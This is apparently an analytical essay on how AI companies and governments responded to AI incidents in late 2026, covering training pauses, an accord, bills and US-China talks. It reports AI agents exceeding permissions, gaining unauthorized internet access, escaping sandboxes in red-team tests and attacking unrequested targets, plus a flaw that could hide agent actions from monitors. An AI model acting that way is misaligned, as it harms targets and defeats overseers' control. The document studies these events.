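On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning intended to prepare models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

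On 1 September, four days after that run started, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. It began releasing Astra to customers on 3 September. The public version refused advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers could use the model's full abilities.

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could have released Astra only if safeguards had brought the model's rating down to Medium. The 2025 version allows OpenAI to develop and release a Critical model if it judges the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI therefore followed its rules, but it had loosened them since 2023. The rules still had some effect. In early August, when OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra was Critical, it stopped any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls.

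The next incident came within weeks, on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that OpenAI's security improvements after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI paused the training, testing and internal use of its most capable models. According to Teknisk Ukeblad, the company said it would resume only when it was confident in new safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

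OpenAI then had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws and found no easy way agents could have escaped without its monitors detecting it. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

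The public learned on 23 October that OpenAI had restarted training three weeks earlier. Until then, a rival deciding whether to slow down as well would have had no announcement of the restart from OpenAI. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but that they had not verified this.

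OpenAI's most costly decision may have been to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. Reuters reported in late September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had dropped the release. The company found a problem before release and gave up the income, as a safety framework is supposed to ensure. Commercial interest could also partly explain the decision, because few businesses want to buy an agent that ignores its instructions.

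OpenAI has since made the original Astra more widely available. On 2 December it agreed to expand access for developers and businesses through Grok Build, a coding tool owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. In August OpenAI had said it would cut the tool off because it wasn't confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the new contract has stronger protections against misuse and that OpenAI has improved its own safeguards.

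### The call for a slower pace

Anthropic also stopped some work after the summer's incidents. On 31 August it said it had halted cybersecurity tests run with outside organisations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a large group of agents could turn on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be hundreds of times the financial loss that counts as a catastrophe under California's law.

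The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer lets independent evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and work out how to check compliance.

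Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step, which is similar to how some regulators place supervisors inside banks. Fudenberg and Koh had earlier suggested it as a remedy for secret racing.

The essay makes one of the better arguments for waiting until danger is clear. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, and studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk.

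He is probably right that safety researchers would learn more from a slowdown now. But governments and companies need time too. In a slower 2023, governments could have set up inspections and companies could have improved their security. *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed in July 2026 and whose phrase Amodei borrowed, said that the tools for slowing the whole frontier still didn't exist.

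Other company heads responded quickly. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis supported the plan as well (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His position is consistent, because a company that will delay a dangerous model by itself doesn't need an agreement to do so. However, it doesn't address what to do about rivals that won't delay theirs.

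The promise about evaluators has been only partly kept. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have given them but says it is less than employees have. Even companies that have done nothing wrong have trade secrets to protect. But an evaluator who sees only selected projects could miss the one that breaks an agreement.

### Anthropic delays its next model

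On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, when it learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as explaining that Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and align the model more closely with what people intend. No incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks.

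Anthropic's delay showed stronger restraint than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic acted before anything had gone wrong with the model. It also went further than the company's policy seemed to require. In February Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause regardless of its rivals, and nine months later it delayed a model without waiting for them to do the same. The wording of a safety framework is therefore a poor guide for forecasters, because companies can weaken a promise before it constrains them and can also do more than they promised once their leaders are frightened.

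Anthropic used the delay to move staff. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to working on safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. The company also fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei admitted would make up for some of the lost time.

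Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between finishing training on a model that advances the frontier and using that model to make later ones more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it is used to build the next one.

A two-week wait slows research only slightly. Suppose a new model would let researchers work 50% faster than the old one does. They can still use the old model during the wait, so in 14 days they do about as much as they would have done in nine days with the new one. They lose less than five days. On the same assumption, they would lose 30 days in a 90-day wait.

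Amodei wants the law to require something closer to the longer wait. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for frontier development overall. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes the speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable model to develop the next one. Public agencies or licensed testers could also block a model's training or release.

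Amodei still opposes a pause in AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people couldn't build AI safely. thezvi objects that he doesn't explain how the company would find out that it was wrong. The objection matters to anyone who expects developers to restrain themselves, because Anthropic's promise to stop depends on its leaders changing their minds about the belief they founded the company on.

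The proposed law also has critics on the other side. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had said a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also thinks the largest companies, which can afford many lawyers, would write the rules and shut out competitors.

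### OpenAI proposes a ceiling

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They think even a system with good values could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each one.

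OpenAI suggests evaluating models partly by their perplexity, a measure of how well they predict the next word of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain as someone choosing between ten equally likely words, so lower is better. The measure is simple, but Diario TI reports that Pachocki, who introduced the idea, admits it is hard to compare between companies. It also doesn't capture improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step.

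The bigger gap is enforcement. Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on the limits among themselves, but Diario TI points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI does describe the problem well, saying that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that a developer which slows down alone can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. In this situation, the game-theory models predict that careful developers will give up on caution.

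### How much the pauses cost

The table lists the main things that OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026.

| Company | What it held back | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wider release of Claude Mythos | February to June | About 4 months |
| OpenAI | Training to prepare models for release | Announced 18 August | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | Some security tests and riskier training | Announced 31 August | Several weeks for the training |
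| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | At least 6 weeks |

On a generous reading, these are real sacrifices in a close race. If the leading American companies are three months apart, six weeks is nearly half of the leader's advantage. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley argues that the November announcement was more than a delay because the company also gave up researchers who had been making its models more capable. The simple version of the race game, in which each developer hurries whatever the others do, doesn't predict any of this.

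The sceptical reading is that the companies gave up little and kept racing. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough to begin. Meanwhile, it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay was announced.

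The share price is weak evidence, as Tech Trenches acknowledges, because index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. A detail in the same post counts against the idea that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity. The company had already told investors in October, in its prospectus's list of risks, that it had put off training a new model for more than a month. A company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus, and it gains little by telling investors that it may fall behind.

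I̶t seems likely, then, that the delays were real but cheap compared with what the late-response claim needs.

A company that pauses for 11 days to repair its security has shown that it will accept a small loss to avoid an embarrassing and possibly dangerous failure, but not that it would stop for a year while a rival overtook it. In each case the company also chose when to resume, and it did not make resuming conditional on safety research having caught up with the models.

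OpenAI's responses also weaken the case for relying on danger thresholds. When Astra reached the Critical level, the company restricted some of its features and began to release it two days later. It went further after agents escaped, and stopped training. This suggests that developers will respond to alarming incidents but may find ways to continue after a predefined limit is reached. If so, their restraint depends on there continuing to be warnings that people survive.

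The companies did very well on speed. OpenAI stopped its most advanced work within days of the September incident, whereas the quickest binding rule among the historical cases took 11 months. If the danger comes in small, visible steps, developers can respond much faster than legislatures. But speed alone didn't solve the problem, because the September incident resulted from inadequate repairs after July.

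### Developers that carried on

Google supported a slower pace but kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee, who said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", one of the two developments that had persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown.

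Anthropic and Google differed less than it appears. Anthropic released at least three models between Amodei's two essays, and Google may have delayed training without announcing it. Customers would have had trouble telling from the companies' products which one had slowed down.

Developers of open-weight models also kept releasing them. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August, three weeks after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports that Xiaomi, another Chinese company, published the weights of MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September and said the model scored 46.3 on a general index of AI ability. GPT-6 Astra had scored 53 on the same index earlier that month.

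These releases don't show that Chinese developers are reckless, because their models are behind the American ones and may not yet have the abilities that frightened OpenAI and Anthropic. But a developer that is behind gains whenever the leaders wait. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If the Americans lost six weeks every year and Chinese developers lost none, a six-month lead would last a little over four years and a one-year lead almost nine.

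An occasional delay like Anthropic's would therefore not use up the lead. Long waits after every new model would use it up much sooner, which is partly why Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China over safety while still restricting China's access to advanced chips.

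## How governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

Because company delays last only a few weeks, restraining AI falls mostly to governments. The months since July 2026 are a partial test of whether they will do it. AI agents had broken into real organisations, the heads of the largest laboratories had asked for a slower pace, and lawmakers could no longer say the danger existed only in theory. If clear danger leads to strict rules, some sign of this should have appeared by December.

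The 2026 incidents are only a partial test of the late-response claim, mainly because the break-ins did little lasting damage, so its defenders can say that governments still haven't seen a clear danger. The result also depends heavily on one country, since most frontier developers are American and answer to a president who dislikes regulation. Five months is also a short time. The American response to thalidomide, the fastest of the historical cases, took 11 months, and an equally fast response to the July attack would produce a law in June 2027.

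### The White House accord

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

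The accord is one page long. Each company that signed promises to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also promises to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator and to have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

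Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no government auditor and no common method of testing. So two companies could pass their audits while meeting quite different standards. The accord is weaker than the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024 because it sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, but it is stronger on outside checks. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

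Nine weeks later, on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have their board committees meet by then. Few laws take effect that quickly, but a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

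Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force, which will coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is due within 120 days of the 4 October announcement, or by about 1 February, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the American law firm Crowell & Moring. The force's stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI, so it may not recommend anything that would slow American companies.

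On the day of the accord, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The order may cause confusion because some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence as researchers define it, while officials following the order would use the same word for an ordinary chatbot.

In June Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary process for examining frontier models before their release. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the White House described the process to a few technology companies in August but had not published the details by 10 September. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked to see the details, and one organisation sued. A developer is unlikely to slow down because of a review whose terms its rivals and the public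 can't see, though companies may have good reasons to keep test results secret.

### Powers the government already had

In June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, the US Commerce Department used export controls under existing law to bar foreign nationals from using two frontier models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find and exploit security weaknesses. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

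The export control is some of the best evidence that a government can act fast, but it also shows the drawbacks of using a power designed for something else. An export control can keep a model from foreigners, but it doesn't make the model safer for Americans to use or stop a developer from training a more dangerous one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and the later halts to OpenAI's training were the company's own decisions.

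Officials also had the power to investigate AI companies. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have been the original reason for it. Senator Josh Hawley's investigation was a direct response to the attack. LaCasse reports that he sent OpenAI 16 questions about it and gave the company until 1 October to answer. Such inquiries can uncover facts that a company would rather keep private, which helps with warning and agreement. But neither inquiry had produced a rule for frontier developers by early December.

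### The elections and three bills

Congress passed no AI safety law before the November elections. In September, two Republican senators and a Democrat were negotiating a bill that people close to the talks considered the only realistic chance of such a law. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House wouldn't act before a six-week recess, and warned against smothering American innovation.

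Some lawmakers did change their assessment of the danger. Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for testing AI systems. In a letter quoted by Solender, they wrote that the recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do. This is what optimists expect a warning shot to achieve. The senators had written their bill before the incidents, which also fits Birkland's finding that disasters help people who already have a solution.

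On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two thirds of each house, which means about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted. A strict law is therefore unlikely before Trump's term ends in January 2029, unless he accepts it or many Republicans vote to override his veto.

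The main bills differ in what would trigger them and what they would let the government do.

| Bill | Trigger | Main power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use | Introduced in July; one of its two authors is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | Order a company to shut down or limit a model | Introduced in July; not passed |
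| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None; the ban would apply once the bill became law | Bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists | Introduced in both houses in September; not passed |

All three bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their supporters will have to introduce them again.

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to waiting for danger before acting, because officials could order a shutdown only in an emergency. It would require companies to stay able to shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could fine a company up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. But officials would need to know which model to shut down. OpenAI took a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, so even an order issued that day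 would have come after the attack was over.

Officials could use the FRONTIER Act's emergency power earlier, since they wouldn't have to wait for harm. The act also covers models that companies use only internally, which matters because the agents in the July attack were taking part in an internal test. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would also require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. Those would give the Commerce Secretary some evidence to act on. But the Secretary would have to decide that a catastrophe was imminent, and would answer to a president who has called the most serious danger a hoax.

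The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would act before an emergency, but its definition of superintelligence is a problem. The criteria include the abilities to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents got into secured systems in July, and Amodei says AI is already speeding up its own development. The ban could therefore cover existing models if meeting any one criterion were enough. If a system had to meet all of them, the ban might not apply until the system could resist being shut down, though the bill's pause on development would still offer some protection.

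Other proposals rely on the courts. A bill from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy would make developers and operators liable when their AI agents hack someone. A company in Hugging Face's position could then sue without waiting for an official to decide that AI was dangerous. Liability gives developers a reason to prevent break-ins when they could afford to pay the damages. It is a much weaker deterrent against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or leave nobody to bring a suit.

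By 4 December Congress had still not agreed on the core of a law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Lawmakers were discussing federal safety standards, continuous independent testing, compulsory incident reports and kill switches. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits, told AP she was more optimistic than a year earlier and saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress".

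### Disputes over state law and committees

Much of the argument in Washington is about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. AI companies want one set of rules for the whole country. Opponents fear that Congress will remove the states' rules and put little in their place.

Federal proposals to override state AI laws have become much less favourable to AI companies. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump tried to block such laws by executive order, telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court and making states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year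 preemption of state laws*, 2026).

Their FRONTIER Act, introduced the next month, was narrower. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California's law. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a new version that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she hadn't released the full text.

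The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. A stricter bill could therefore lose the Republican support it needs in the Senate.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December about whether federal law should override state AI laws. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that conflicting state rules are hard to follow and cost small companies the most. Some online safety laws, for example, require a service to check its users' ages while restricting the personal information it can collect to do so. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, opposed a three-year freeze on state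 laws, saying that three years is "a lifetime in AI", but he would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government.

A single national rule is probably better for catastrophic risk, since a disaster won't stay in one state. But a freeze on state rules would be dangerous if the federal rule is weak, because states couldn't correct it. Trahan's new version lets states adopt stricter rules, although companies would have to follow them wherever they applied.

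Democrats also disagree about which committees should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own influence. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer kept his post as Democratic leader on 1 December against a rival who wanted a joint committee with the House. Schumer had not said whether he supported one. Such disputes are normal when a majority changes, but they could delay the law by months.

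More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to use its contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to investigate incidents quickly and advise Congress. The caucus is informal and can't compel a company to answer questions, but it could help lawmakers agree on what an incident means before the next one happens.

### What the states did

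California acted first after the July attack. In September, Governor Newsom signed two bills about checking AI systems. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by 1 January 2028, independent organisations that will assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and is meant to keep unregistered companies from selling AI audits. Neither bill includes a kill switch provision like the one in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

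Lawmakers introduced SB 813 in early 2025, so they didn't design it in response to the incidents. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, also before the incidents. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In Illinois, SB 315 requires audits that begin about 18 months after the governor's signature. These laws show that states can regulate frontier developers without waiting for a disaster, but they are weaker evidence that the break-ins of 2026 caused anyone to regulate.

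Some states backed down under pressure. Fiefia's Utah bill, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, passed a House committee without opposition. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which failed in the Senate. Fiefia unseated a state senator in June and plans to bring the bill back.

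Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. The new law relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Colorado's retreat came before July, so it doesn't show how states will respond to federal pressure now. The elections may change that response, because Democrats gained six governorships and full control of six more states.

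### Europe, Britain and China

The European Commission's powers to inspect and restrict frontier models took effect on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The timing was a coincidence, since European lawmakers had set the date two years earlier. This is an argument for preparing early, because the EU would have had no such powers in August if it had started work on its AI Act only after the attack.

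The EU also postponed its duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, through an amending law that came into force on 27 July. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, 16 months and a year later than the original ones. These duties mostly concern how organisations use AI, so the delay does little to weaken the EU's control over frontier developers. But it shows that governments can relax some AI rules in the same month they get a warning about others.

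The same law banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, four months after it came into force. Almost nobody defends such material, and banning it doesn't require predicting what future models will do. European lawmakers can evidently act fairly fast when they agree that something is harmful.

Britain, which held the first AI safety summit in 2023, still had no bill on frontier AI in September 2026. The government's update on AI that month didn't list one. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. In China, rules on AI services that imitate people took effect on 15 July. They came too soon after the attack on Hugging Face to be a response to it, and they deal with a different danger, the effect of these services on their users.

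### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China had the most to gain from a joint response, since each fears the other will continue developing AI if it stops. They held their first formal dialogue on AI in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). At a summit in Washington that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two countries were due to resume the dialogue by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

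A channel for the US and China to report AI incidents to each other could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack unless Washington could explain quickly. But the two governments first have to decide what to report. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

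In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed what Chinese negotiators hoped to settle in November. The two countries would define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, and agree which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what would happen if one side failed to report. This sensible agenda would have addressed some of the disputes over danger thresholds.

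The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports that Trump said the same day that he would not allow strong regulations designed to control and suppress AI.

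The clearest agreement was on military AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. The promise is therefore hard to verify, and it doesn't restrict what either country's companies can build.

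It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, said China and the United States had confirmed a session for 27 November. Three days before the planned session, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion article, was still proposing that the talks move on to what developers must do before they release a system. If the session did take place, it would be the second in about two months, which is quick for rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union did not set up their hotline until 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and they signed a partial ban on nuclear tests the same year. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

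### How far AI could advance before the rules apply

The delays in these laws matter more if AI is advancing quickly. One way to estimate how much is to use the time horizon, or how long a task a model can complete. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic each put its doubling time at about four months. If that continues, the time horizon after *t* months will have risen by a factor of

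2^(*t*/4).

The table applies this to the period between the adoption of several measures and the date on which their main checks begin.

| Measure | Approximate delay | Rise in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| First deadlines under the White House accord | 3 months | 1.7-fold |
| California's independent assessors | 16 months | 16-fold |
| Illinois audits | 18 months | 23-fold |
| California's register of auditors | 28 months | 128-fold |

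Suppose that when the governor of Illinois signs the law, the best model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours. When the audits begin, the best model would be able to complete tasks that take a skilled person about 250 hours, which is more than six weeks of full-time work.

A federal law would probably take longer. If Congress passed one in mid-2027 and gave developers a year to comply, it would take effect about two years after the attack on Hugging Face, and the time horizon would have risen 64-fold by then. During a three-year freeze on state laws, the time horizon would rise 512-fold, which partly supports Fiefia's remark about a lifetime.

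The EU's AI Act took even longer. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, five years and three months later. That slightly overstates the delay, because the original proposal had no specific rules for such models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations and agreed on the final terms in December 2023, still 32 months before the Commission could enforce them.

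These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. METR measured a slower average doubling time of about seven months for the period from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the time horizon would rise only six-fold in 18 months and 11-fold in two years. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody can be sure that the four-month trend has continued.

The time horizon also doesn't measure risk. It comes mainly from software tasks, and a model that can work 23 times as long isn't necessarily 23 times as dangerous. Better safeguards could make it safer than its predecessor, while a single new ability, such as escaping detection, could make it much more dangerous with little change in its time horizon. But the calculation still shows that an auditor in 2028 may have to examine systems very different from those lawmakers had in mind in 2026. A law that applies to whichever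 models are most capable at the time would work better for such changes than one that lists particular dangers.

Emergency powers can avoid much of the delay. The Commerce Department imposed and lifted its controls on Anthropic's models within a single month, and the FRONTIER Act would let it act directly against a dangerous training run. Legislatures are slow to grant such powers, so a government that already had them could wait for clear danger before using them, while one that still had to pass the law might be too late. This undermines the part of the late-response claim that says societies can do little beforehand.

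### Fast mobilisation without a federal rule

The optimistic reading of these five months is that governments responded even though the incidents did little harm. Without any deaths to prompt them, members of both parties proposed emergency powers, the two leading AI powers began formal talks, and a president who had dismissed the danger signed an accord about it. By comparison, the main treaty on CFCs came into force more than 14 years after scientists warned about them in 1974. Congress also tends to act after crises. Solender points out that the Congress elected in 2020 passed the first major gun safety law in decades, along with large bipartisan bills on infrastructure and semiconductors.

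On a pessimistic reading, the United States had several warnings and by early December still had no binding federal rule on how companies build and release frontier models. The administration issued a binding rule in November, but that rule restricted Chinese access to AI chips. The accord is not binding, and the states' new audits begin in 2028 or later. The strongest powers that took effect after the attack were the EU's, and it had decided on them years earlier.

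Some of the political activity may also have had other causes. Voters were angry about data centres as well as worried about AI safety, and a new majority might have opened investigations into technology companies even if no agent had escaped.

What governments have done so far fits the pessimistic reading better, although what they may do next gives more support to the optimistic one. Agreement has clearly spread among lawmakers, but not yet to enough of the people who can block a law. If Congress gave the government an emergency power over frontier models by June 2027, it would match the thalidomide response, after much less harm. The bill would need Trump's signature or dozens of Republican votes to override his veto, and his Commerce Secretary would then decide when to use the power.

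## What the public, experts and forecasters expect

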